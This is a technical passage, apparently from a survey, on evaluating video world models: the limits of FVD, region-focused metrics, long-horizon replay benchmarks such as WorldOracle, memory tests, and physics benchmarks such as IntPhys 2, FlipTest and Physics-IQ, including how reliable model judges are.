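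A model gets a lower, and therefore better, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) when its videos have the same general look and variety as real ones. FVD doesn't measure whether each video matches its actions. If a model produced exactly the recorded videos but assigned each one to the wrong action sequence, its FVD would still be zero.

FVD is also poor at detecting bad motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two sets of distorted real videos. They applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a video in one set, and a different one to each frame in the other, which made those videos flicker. Individual frames had almost the same quality in both sets, and the flicker raised FVD by only 4–36% across six datasets. In one example, a badly flickering set with slightly milder warping scored 310.5, better than the steady set's 317.1.

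They then removed motion by repeating the first frame of each generated video sixteen times. From 16,384 of these frozen clips, they used an optimiser to select about 2,000 that together gave a low FVD. The selection cut the score by 32–55%. For one generator of time-lapse skies, the selected frozen clips scored 115.6, while its moving clips scored 157.1.

Ge and colleagues trace the bias to I3D's training. I3D learned to recognise human actions, and a network can identify "playing saxophone" from the saxophone without using any information about movement. When they replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, selecting among frozen clips lowered the score by only 5–13%.

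Lee and Kim (2026) confirmed this in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* by splitting the distance into directions in the feature space. For videos with flickering motion blur, the ten main appearance directions accounted for 66% of the distance under I3D, and the ten main flicker directions accounted for 27%. Under VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. For videos from a real video generator, the appearance share was about twice the flicker share under I3D, and the two were equal under VideoMAE-v2, at just under 10% each. Most of the difference between that generator's videos and real ones therefore lay outside both groups of directions.

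FVD also needs many videos. In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) found that FVD took 4,350 clips of human actions to come within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. Their replacement, JEDi, needed 700. It uses features from V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict missing parts of a video in an abstract feature space. It compares how similar videos are within each set and between the sets, without assuming that the features follow a bell curve. On average, it agreed with human ratings 34% better than FVD. GameNGen's FVD scores, 114 for 16 frames and 186 for 32, came from only 512 trajectories. Since small samples tend to inflate FVD, comparing these scores with results from larger samples would tend to understate GameNGen's quality.

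Valevski and colleagues also showed ten human raters 130 short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game and asked them to pick the real one. The raters were right 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, while guessing would give 50%. In another 150 comparisons of three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right exactly 50% of the time.

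The test shows that GameNGen's short videos looked convincing, even after long play. But the raters only watched, so they could not check whether pressing a key had the right effect. The clips were also no longer than the model's memory of 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds, which made it hard to notice if the model lost information over a longer period. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often recognise the real game after a few seconds of play.

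### Scoring the parts that matter

Newer metrics give more weight to the robot and the objects it handles. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) weights the squared error at each pixel by

w = 0.01 + m

where m is the largest change at that pixel, relative to the first frame, in the real video. An error in a pixel that changes by 0.5 then counts 51 times as much as one in a pixel that never changes. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) instead computes PSNR and SSIM only inside the region that moves. In the earlier example, PSNR measured inside the apple's outline would drop from 20 to 10 dB when the apple vanishes.

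Both methods use motion in the real video to find the important region, so they can largely miss errors where nothing moves in that video. For example, the model may predict a successful pick when the real gripper misses and the apple stays still. Unless something passes in front of the apple, its pixels don't change in the real video, so the model's failure to show it still hanging there hardly counts.

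Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, avoid this by outlining the robot arms and the handled objects in every real frame, whether they move or not. Within the outlines, they combine PSNR, LPIPS and the similarity of V-JEPA features so that a severe error in any one of the three lowers the total. To check the metric, they blurred a real frame of a robot picking fruit. As they increased the blur inside the outlines, the score fell from 100 to 81.2, 61.5 and 43.7. Applying the strongest blur to the background alone left the score at 100, and an extra apple there would not lower it either. Harmless changes can still lower the score, which fell by 8 to 10 points when they made the image 20% brighter or darker.

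In one study, 119 participants compared pairs of predictions with the real video. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's four metrics, including this one, in 88–93% of cases.

Object-level scores compare an object's position or outline and ignore its appearance. *GroundedDream* (2026) tracks the target object in the predicted and real videos and reports the distance between its two positions in each frame, alongside PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD. *Towards High-Consistency Embodied World Model with Multi-View Trajectory Videos* (2025) measures how well the object's outlines overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A vanished apple scores 0, and an apple shifted so that half of it overlaps the real one scores 1/3. These scores depend on a tracker or segmentation network, which may lose a blurred object.

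*MiraBench* (2026) uses a model to judge whether objects stay visible and undistorted and whether any appear or disappear without cause. The score is the share of episodes that pass. It excludes task success by design, so a video of a hallucinated success can pass.

### The case for cheap checks

These tests are easy to repeat on the same recordings after every change to a model, and they quickly reveal gross failures such as a frozen scene or a dissolving robot arm. They can also help find the source of an error. In *MOSH-WM* (2026), an object-based model reconstructed frames with an SSIM of 0.98 but predicted future frames with an SSIM of 0.89. Since reconstruction was nearly perfect, most of the prediction error came from the dynamics.

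There is some evidence that visual quality correlates with usefulness. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of simulated robot rollouts from a public challenge. Metrics of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, partly because the four-point rating scale gave an extra point for good visual quality whether or not the predicted outcome was right. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the ratings, since a completely static video scores well on that metric even though it doesn't respond to any action.

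Simple baselines make such failures easier to spot. On 650 recordings, Chen and colleagues compared their world model with a cross-fade from the first frame to the last. The cross-fade had a PSNR of 22.0 dB, compared with 17.7 dB for the pretrained model and 19.8 dB for the best retrained version. An ordinary video predictor trained on the same data reached 23.4 dB, so the task was learnable. The decoder could rebuild real frames at 26.7 dB, so the errors came mainly from the predicted latent states. But the cross-fade outscored every version of the world model even though it showed the moving object only as a ghost, so a higher PSNR would not have shown that the motion was right.

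## Long rollouts compared with recorded executions

A robot arm takes minutes to fill a crate, so a model that predicts correctly only one second ahead may be of little use. Replay testing measures how long the predictions stay accurate. As in the short-horizon tests, the tester gives the model the start of a recording and the robot's commands, then compares its predictions with the recorded video. But the model must predict the rest of the episode from its own output, without any more real images.

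The recordings need to include failures, since otherwise a model that always predicts success would get every outcome right. If the gripper closes on air in a recording but the model predicts a successful grasp, comparing the two reveals the error.

### Reading a horizon curve

A horizon curve plots error against the time since the last real image. It usually rises, but its shape matters as much as its height. Suppose two models predict where an apple goes over thirty seconds, and a tester measures the error in centimetres for each five-second interval:

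| Seconds | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, error in the interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B, error in the interval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Model A, average so far | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Model B, average so far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Both models have an average error of 3.5 cm over the clip. Model A is slightly wrong from the start and gets steadily worse, while model B is almost exact for twenty seconds and then wrongly predicts that the apple is dropped. B is the better choice for planning a ten-second movement, and an engineer improving B should look at second 20. The average over the clip doesn't show when the errors occur, and a running average obscures much of this too. At second 25, B's running average is only 2.3 cm, but its actual error is 9.5 cm.

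Averaging over many clips can also hide sudden failures. If B drops the apple at second 5 in one clip and at second 25 in another, its mean error over a hundred clips rises gently and looks like A's. To avoid this, a tester can set an error limit, such as 3 cm, and plot the share of clips still within it at each moment.

The error curve can flatten even when the predictions are poor. Once an object's predicted position is unrelated to its real one, the error stops growing because both positions are still within the frame. It therefore helps to plot the error of a trivial prediction, such as the first frame repeated, on the same chart. If the model's error reaches that line, its predictions are no more accurate than the repeated frame.

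### WorldOracle

WorldOracle, the benchmark by Duan and colleagues whose image metric covers only the robot and the objects it handles, is a replay test against real executions. It has 335 episodes:

| Who or what acts | Episodes | Average length | Training data for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 robot, human operators | 100 | 119 s | 1,779 episodes recorded for the benchmark |
| AgiBot G2 robot, autonomous policy | 60 | 23 s | The same |
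| YAM robot, human operators | 75 | 123 s | A public dataset with different scenes |
| Human hands | 100 | 125 s | None |

The four tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening or closing drawers. The policy episodes omit the drawer task, and the YAM episodes omit the pouring task. Each long episode contains several attempts. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail, twice the share in the AgiBot training data, so a model that has learned to predict success does badly.

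WorldOracle has four metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- *Physical state correctness* checks outcomes. For the real image at the end of each attempt, a vision-language model writes simple statements, such as "The banana is on the table", and people check them. The model judge then decides which of them hold in the predicted image.
- *Interaction spatial alignment* checks positions. Software matches visual features of the real arm and objects to the predicted frame and measures how far they are from where they should be. A typical shift of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, a shift of 150 pixels brings the score to zero, and doubtful matches lower it.
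- *Key interaction area fidelity* is the image metric.
- *Multi-view action coherence* repeats the alignment check for the arm in three camera views, for models that predict all three.

The single-view total is the average of the first three. Duan and colleagues tested seven models: IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0 and Cosmos 3 on the robots, and Cosmos 3, JointControlVideo and OSCAR on human hands. On the human-operated AgiBot episodes, the results were:

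| Model | Total, first 30 s | Total, full episode | Outcomes, full episode | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 | 73.49 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 | 25.26 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 | 18.10 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 | 29.44 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 | 37.60 |

The models below GE-Sim 2.0 rank in the reverse order over the full episode from their order at thirty seconds. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but Cosmos 3 is clearly ahead of IRASim at thirty seconds and clearly behind it over the full episode. Testing only thirty-second clips would therefore have led to the wrong choice of runner-up for two-minute jobs.

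The decline is also steeper than the full-episode scores show, because they include the first thirty seconds. Cosmos 3's alignment was 67.4 in that period and 25.3 overall. Since thirty seconds is about a quarter of an episode, its alignment in the rest must have averaged about 11. The same calculation for GE-Sim 2.0 gives about 71. The benchmark's horizon curves are also running averages. Cosmos 3's curve stays above IRASim's through second 60 and is below it by second 70, so its predictions must have become worse than IRASim's some time before the curves crossed.

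All the models predict the arm better than the objects it handles. In the first thirty seconds of these episodes, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas an object's path depends on contact. Even a nearly perfect prediction of the arm doesn't guarantee the right outcome. Over full episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for the arm across three cameras but only 60 for outcomes. In one example from the benchmark, the predicted motion was well aligned, scoring 80.8, but the prediction left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

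GE-Sim 2.0 receives the arm's path drawn on the camera image, which may explain its lead. Duan and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture, memory and training. GE-Sim 2.0's developers had trained it on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the test robot. Its lead over the next model at thirty seconds fell from about 20 points on the test robot to about 7 on the YAM robot.

In the fruit task, a frozen scene can earn partial credit on the outcome score because the statements cover every fruit whose position is clear, including those that nobody touched. This may be why JointControlVideo's outcome score on human hands held steady, at 55 for the first thirty seconds and 56 for the full episode, while its image fidelity fell from 21 to 8. Duan and colleagues interpret the steady score as a sign that the model keeps the physics roughly plausible. They also tested the judge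 on 40 events by replacing the image at the end of an attempt with the one from the end of the previous attempt. The score for the statement that had changed fell by only 68% on average, so the judge still gave some credit to images of the wrong moment.

### Commands that never react

In the policy episodes, a policy chose each command from observations of the real robot, pausing and making corrections as it went. In the replay, the model receives those commands as a fixed list. If the predicted gripper is a centimetre to the left of the real one, the next command is still the one chosen for the real gripper's position, so it doesn't correct the error.

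Replay can make a model look worse than it would be in use, because a policy that watched the predicted images might correct a small slip before it became a missed grasp. It can also make a model look better, because replay never reaches the unrecorded situations that a reacting policy may steer the model into. So a high replay score doesn't show that a policy would do as well on the robot as it does inside the model. Replay also doesn't test how the model responds to commands that nobody sent, since that requires changing the actions.

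A single recording is also an imperfect reference, because the same commands can produce different results. An apple on the rim of the crate might fall in on one run and out on the next. Testers could measure this variation by repeating the commands on the real robot and scoring the second recording against the first. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the gap between GE-Sim 2.0's score of 63 and a perfect 100 is due to model error.

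### Exact states and missing recordings

A deterministic simulator removes that uncertainty. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) built simple scenes in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as a rolling body or a bouncing ball, and added existing benchmarks such as Atari games. The models received the state directly, including positions and velocities where the scene had them, instead of images. The same state and action always led to the same next state, so neither chance nor missing information could explain an error.

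Each model received ten true steps and then predicted ninety more from the actions alone. Li and colleagues compared four architectures, all trained on the same randomly collected episodes: the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a transformer, a diffusion model, and MoSim, which learns how fast the state changes. Their mean squared errors included:

| Task | Recurrent | Transformer | Diffusion | MoSim |
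|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating body | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |
| Rolling body | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |
| Spinning body | 341.6 | 64.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| *Pong* | 1,095 | 546 | 333 | 2,684 |

The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. MoSim was extremely accurate for some smooth motions but the least accurate of the four on *Pong*, where the state can change abruptly.

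The horizon curves, unlike these averages, show that MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially over longer horizons. MoSim computes each state from the previous one alone, so it has little information for correcting its errors. The other three models' errors rose less. Li and colleagues suggest that those models gradually lose the information they started with and rely on the general dynamics they have learned. If so, their flatter curves don't indicate accuracy. In the spinning task, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest, so a low error late in a rollout may only mean that the scene has become easy to predict.

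Some long-horizon tests have no recording to compare with. *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight world models and video generators the same starting scenes and nine rounds of instructions, then scored each round for consistent content and style. WAN 2.1's score fell from about 90% to 30%. MiniMax, Cosmos 1 and Gen-3 dropped below 60% after round seven. PAN, built by the same team as the benchmark, declined little and scored highest from the fourth round on.

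These round-by-round scores show when a model starts to fail, but the benchmark's overall consistency score does not. If sₜ is the score in round t and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the overall score is

s₁ exp(−λ × average of |sₜ − s₁|)

A model that collapses in the last few rounds gets the same score as one that declines steadily if both start at the same level and have the same average change. Without a recorded outcome to compare against, a model can also score well by predicting a wrong outcome and staying consistent with it.

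A rollout described as "stable" may not be accurate. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report that their model runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second. They added a little noise to its past latent states during training to make it less sensitive to errors in its own output. Their side-by-side comparison with recorded frames covers only about 190 steps. In the ten-minute rollouts, a user gives commands as the video runs. Unless a real robot has carried out the same commands, such a rollout can show only that the video stays coherent.

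### Looking away and back

Memory tests turn the camera away from an object and then back, because a robot's camera also loses sight of things and sees them again later. The object should still be there, and any change under way, such as ice melting, should have continued while it was out of view.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoBench*, made 360 recordings of this kind, 196 in a game engine and 164 with a real camera. In one, someone pours powder while the camera looks elsewhere. Ten models generated a video from the first frame and a text description, and seven of them also received the camera path or equivalent actions. For the frames after the camera's return, a detector looked for the object:

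reappearance score = sum of the detector's confidence in each frame ÷ number of frames

Where the detector found nothing, the frame counted as zero. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58.

机器之心's news report on the benchmark, *世界模型评测的最大盲区，被这个新基准捅破了* (July 2026), lists the six kinds of failure that the researchers identified. The object can vanish, change identity, return to its initial state or jump to another place. The model can also invent a new background, or the camera can drift off its path. Invented backgrounds were the most common failure in the game-engine scenes, and changes of identity were the most common in the real scenes.

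The reappearance score covers only part of this list, because the detector may give an ice cube that never melted as high a confidence score as one that did. To check the object's condition, Chen and colleagues used a model judge that answered yes-or-no questions. HunyuanWorldPlay passed 55.6% of the memory questions. The judge agreed with human respondents on 93% of a sample of questions, but the respondents watched the real recordings, and generated videos are probably harder to judge.

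LTX-Video did even better on the memory questions, at 57.0%, and had the third-highest reappearance score. It received no camera path and barely moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. A memory test must therefore first check that the object went out of view.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, include such checks in their benchmark, WRBench. In one test, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, and the camera turns away and comes back. WRBench scores separately whether the camera moved as requested, whether the cat came back into view clearly enough to judge, and whether it was then on the bed. The last score uses only videos that pass the second check. Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, objects tended to reappear as they were when the camera turned away, with the cat still on the floor. The models had more difficulty with changes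 to an object that stayed in place than with movements to a new place. In the Wan family, the only one for which Lu and colleagues give figures by size, the score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

*World Observer* (2026) raises an objection to MemoBench, WRBench and a similar test.

*World Observer* (2026) points out that a model judge can rate whether an object's reappearance looks natural, but can't verify where the object went while it was hidden. For example, a cat on the bed may look natural even if it should have run out of the room. MemoBench also compares pixels with its recordings, but the best model reached only 15.4 dB, a match too poor to reveal much about one object.

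*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to repeated returns. In some of its 260 cases, the camera turns away and back three times, and software compares each return with the same initial view. Between the first return and the third, the average score of nine models fell by 0.23 for an object's appearance and by 0.22 for a person's identity, on a scale of 0 to 1. Part of the loss came from the camera, which followed its path less accurately with each turn. But scores for the surroundings still fell by 0.14 to 0.15 in the cases where the camera had properly left and returned, so a test with a single return overstates how long a model's memory lasts.

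The model HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of unchanging content but scored only 0.29 for events that should continue out of view. Zhou and colleagues conclude that keeping a scene intact and keeping it evolving are separate abilities. However, the low score comes mostly from the model failing to start events, rather than failing to remember them. An event scores zero unless it visibly starts before the camera turns away, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of events. For those it did start, its score works out to about 0.93, though these may have been the easier ones.

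Zhou and colleagues also varied how much of the past one model, LingBot-World-v2, could use. Its score for people's identity was 0.39 with only recent frames, 0.53 with the full history, and 0.55 with a selection of recent frames and older ones showing the same part of the scene. The selection also scored higher than the full history on all four measures of continuing events and took 18% less time, but the full history was better for the appearance and shape of objects.

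## Tests of physical plausibility

A model can keep a scene intact through a long rollout and still move objects in physically impossible ways. Physics tests look for such errors. Some test whether the model can tell possible events from impossible ones in existing videos, while others have the model generate a video and check whether it is physically plausible.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) measures whether impossible events surprise a model. In Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a model answers the same question about each of two nearly identical videos. Physics-IQ, the benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025), has models continue a filmed experiment and compares the result with the real film.

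| Test | Items | Chance | People | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 1,416 videos | 50% | 96.4% | 57.5% |
| MVP | 55,000 questions | 25% | 92.9% | 40.2% |
| Physics-IQ | 396 videos | None | None; a second real take scores 100 | 29.5 |

### Surprise at impossible events

Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as one solid object passing through another, so developmental psychologists use looking time to study what infants expect. IntPhys 2 adapts this method to test models. Its videos, made in a game engine, cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

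Each scene comes as four videos. In one, a ball hits a brick and changes direction, and in another it rolls straight through the brick. The other two show the same paths without the brick, so the straight path is possible and the sudden turn is not. Since each path is possible once and impossible once, a model can't succeed just by preferring one kind of motion.

For a model that predicts video, testers measure surprise as prediction error. They cut each video into short overlapping windows, have the model predict the end of each window from its beginning, and record the error. The model is correct on a pair of possible and impossible videos if its error is larger for the impossible one. Testers instead ask vision-language models whether the events are possible.

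Prediction error also depends on the scene, because a still crate is easier to predict than moving leaves. IntPhys 2 controls for this by comparing videos that differ only in the critical event. For videos without such a partner, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, use the difference

B = E_static − E_video

where E_video is the error on the video and E_static is the average error on motionless clips made from two of its own frames. A higher B means that the motion was easy to predict for a scene of that difficulty.

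V-JEPA, the latent video model, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which had simple scenes, but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored highest among the models tested, at 57.5%. That figure overstates its performance because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from about a dozen settings. On a held-out set, where they ran each model only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%. Poor memory may explain part of the gap. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier tests, and a model that has lost track of a hidden object cannot detect that it failed to reappear.

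### Pairs that defeat shortcuts

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model can answer many questions about a video from the wording, a single frame or the look of the objects. If most test videos with a crate in view end with an apple in it, a model that sees a crate can answer "yes" to "Does the apple land in the crate?" and usually be right. The MVP benchmark blocks this shortcut by pairing each video with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. Random guessing between two answers therefore scores 25% on average, and giving the same answer to both videos scores zero.

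*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that generate video. It uses 300 pairs of starting images, with the two images in each pair on opposite sides of a physical tipping point. For example, a box overhangs a table edge by slightly too little to fall in one image and by just enough to fall in the other. The tested model generates a video from each image, and two models used as judges label what happens in it. The best of 11 models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated pairs right, an average of 18.3%.

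This is below the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because the models tended to generate the same outcome twice. Among the pairs that the judges could read clearly, this happened in 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because an unclear video or a disagreement between the judges also counts as a failure.

A model could pass some pairs by reacting to any change in the image. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made sets of four images in equal steps, with only the middle step crossing the tipping point. They then calculated

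selective sensitivity = rate of changed outcomes at the middle step − rate at the outer steps

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in text, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, which gave it a sensitivity of 0.46. The video models scored between −0.07 and 0.07, and none of their scores was distinguishable from zero.

The images contain the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs directly and 93.3% when it wrote code to measure the image. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash's average rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out what would happen rather than from being unable to draw it. The scenes are "realistic" only in a loose sense, because 59 of the 300 images came from footage with a recorded outcome and the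 rest were edited photographs or synthetic stills.

Gemini 4 Argon's result also suggests that the 2025 scores on MVP and IntPhys 2 are a poor guide to the performance of current vision-language models, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Continuing a filmed experiment

For Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments from three angles and repeated each one. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck in the middle. The model receives a text description and either the first three seconds of the film or only the last frame of those three seconds. It then generates the next five seconds.

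Software marks the pixels that change in the real and generated videos and compares the two sets of marks. The first measure compares where motion occurs, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap ratio that other tests apply to object outlines. The second compares the marks frame by frame to include timing, and the third accounts for how much motion occurs at each place. The fourth is the squared pixel error. Each experiment was filmed twice to show how much these measures vary between real runs, and the agreement between the two real takes defines a score of 100. Replay tests such as WorldOracle lack this baseline.

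The best of the first eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora's videos were the most realistic, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correctly picked the generated video from a pair only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet Sora came last on physics, at 10.0, partly because its videos often cut to another camera shot, which the measures penalise heavily. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models, but eight are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

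Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the 198 videos used for scoring. They found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of them, and in 59 they found movement unrelated to the experiment, such as that of a rotating apparatus. They corrected these problems and scored each video separately:

score = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE/v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_IoU/r_IoU)]

Here v is calculated between the generated video and the first real take, r is calculated between the second take and the first, and the sum covers the three motion measures. When something should move, a frozen video scores zero for motion but can still score up to 25 points out of 100 on the pixel comparison.

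The corrections changed the ranking of six newer models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last, while Grok Imagine Video took the lead with 34.8. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reached 44.47 by generating three videos with MiniMax-H3 and keeping the one their surprise-based measure rated best. Picking one of the three at random would have scored 40.59, so selection added 3.88 points.

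Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original version of the benchmark in a single run in October 2025, but averaged 12.7 on the same prompts in April 2026. A score for a company-hosted model may therefore stop being valid even if the benchmark doesn't change.

Like other comparisons with a single recording, Physics-IQ can also penalise a different but equally valid outcome, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge.

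### What models learn from simple mechanics

Large video models train on so much footage that it is hard to tell whether they have learned a physical law or seen a similar clip. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* by training video models from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator. The videos showed simple events, such as balls moving at constant speed, colliding or following a curved path.

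The models were almost perfect on new cases within the range of the training data. They also got better at combining familiar objects and motions in new ways as the training data covered more combinations. But they failed outside the training range, and larger models and more data didn't fix this. When the training data contained slow and fast balls but none in between, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to drift towards one of the familiar speeds, although nothing was pushing it.

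Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. Which example counted as closest depended most on colour, then on size, speed and shape. This is nearly the reverse of the order mechanics would suggest, because colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

Later results on large commercial and open models are consistent with this, but they can't confirm the mechanism because the training data are unknown. In FlipTest, the largest Cosmos 3 model solved 13.7% of pairs and a smaller one solved 10.7%. A version of Wan 2.2 with extra training in reasoning scored 14.0%, the same as the original.

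### Two rankings from late 2026

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measure physical quantities in the generated video and so need no film for comparison. Their 40 tasks cover mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, magnetism and other topics. For a ball thrown at 45° with speed v, the maximum height is H = v²/4g and the range is R = v²/g, so

H/R = 1/4

whatever the speed or the strength of gravity. Software can measure both lengths in pixels, without knowing the scale of the scene. Most measurements turn a relative error e into a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a sets the tolerance. In a task that compares two pendulums, a is 0.2, so an error of 20% earns half the points.

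The total combines this physics score P with a consistency score C from a model judge, which checks that the required objects and events are visible:

S = 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and 0.15C otherwise

机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026) reports scores for eight models, based on 1,280 videos. Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. All eight scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, where the correct result is a nearly still picture. Free fall was much harder, with an average of 98.75 for consistency but only 13.88 for physics. In the article's two free-fall examples, the balls remained clearly visible but fell at a nearly constant speed instead of accelerating.

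Gao and colleagues checked the software by running it on 480 animations that obeyed the relevant laws. The average physics score was 97.5, so measurement error can explain little of the models' low scores, at least in scenes as clean as an animation.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published a broader ranking on 24 November. BAAI tested 16 video-generating world models on 1,113 questions covering 14 abilities, according to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32. Closed models averaged 48.7 and open ones 30.3, and the best open model, MiniMax-H3, came eighth. BAAI found weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physical laws and cause and effect. The total score combines these with other abilities, so Kling's 53.32 does not mean that its physics was right 53% of the time. The score also cannot be compared with Seedance's 57.76.

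### How far to trust model judges

WorldModelBench uses human judgement instead of measurement. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 67,000 human labels on videos that 14 models generated from 350 combinations of image and text. The labels record whether a video follows its instruction, looks sensible and breaks physical rules, for example when an object changes size for no reason. The benchmark has no chance level or separate human score because human ratings are the standard. Li and colleagues also trained a small judge model on the labels, which predicted violations with an average accuracy 8.6% higher than GPT-4o's.

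Without such training, model judges are better at recognising objects than at judging physics. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 answered 88.4% of questions about objects correctly but only 64.6% of those about physics. In their own study, people rated 320 videos, and a judge based on Qwen3.6-27B scored the same ones. For 917 pairs of videos from the same task, they checked whether two sources ranked the pair the same way, counting matching ties as agreement:

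| Compared with a human rater | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 43.4% |
| Measurement software | 51.6% |
| Another human rater | 56.6% |

The measurements matched human opinion more closely than the judge did. But human opinion is a rough standard for this kind of physics, because people agreed with each other on little more than half of the pairs, and few viewers can see whether a ball is accelerating at the right rate.

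Several errors of model judges are well known:

- *Missed events.* The Gemini models in IntPhys 2 sampled one frame per second. An apple falls a metre in less than half a second, so such a judge might never see it in the air.
- *Sensitivity to wording.* Changing the prompt had a large effect on accuracy in IntPhys 2. NVIDIA found that judges usually rate quality more accurately when the prompt tells them that a model made the video and that it may be poor.
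- *Sensitivity to noise.* Answers in IntPhys 2 could change between copies of a scene that looked identical to people.
- *Wrong reasons.* In the Physics-IQ study, Gemini 1.5 Pro often identified the generated video correctly but gave an explanation unrelated to what the video showed.

Judges may also be lenient. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rate videos from CogVideoX1.5-5B for physical common sense, and it gave 68% of them at least four points out of five. CogVideoX1.5-5B scored 18.0 on Physics-IQ Verified and 18.8 in Gao and colleagues' test. The prompts were different, so the gap could partly reflect real differences in how plausible the videos were.

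Judges are more reliable when they only report what happens. FlipTest's judges say whether the box fell, and the tester already knows whether it should have. But tests based on measurements can still depend on a judge. In Gao and colleagues' formula, a video with perfect physics gets 97 points if the judge gives it 80 for consistency, but fewer than 12 if the judge gives it 79.

### Possible, but wrong for the action

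A predicted video can obey the laws of physics and still be wrong, because those laws usually allow many futures. Suppose a robot holds an apple above the ground and receives the command to open its gripper, but the video shows the gripper staying closed and carrying the apple to a crate. The apple stays solid and the arm moves smoothly, so a judge of physical plausibility has no reason to object, even though the command would have made the robot drop the apple. A hallucinated success can pass a physics test for the same reason.

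FlipTest reveals a similar error involving starting conditions. A box that stays on the table looks normal in both videos of a pair, and only its position in the first frame shows that one video is wrong. A tester looking for the equivalent error with actions must know what each command would really do. Physics-IQ compares generated videos with real footage, so it can reject a plausible video with the wrong outcome, but it provides no motor commands and only one course of events for each experiment.

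## Tests of whether a model tracks the true state

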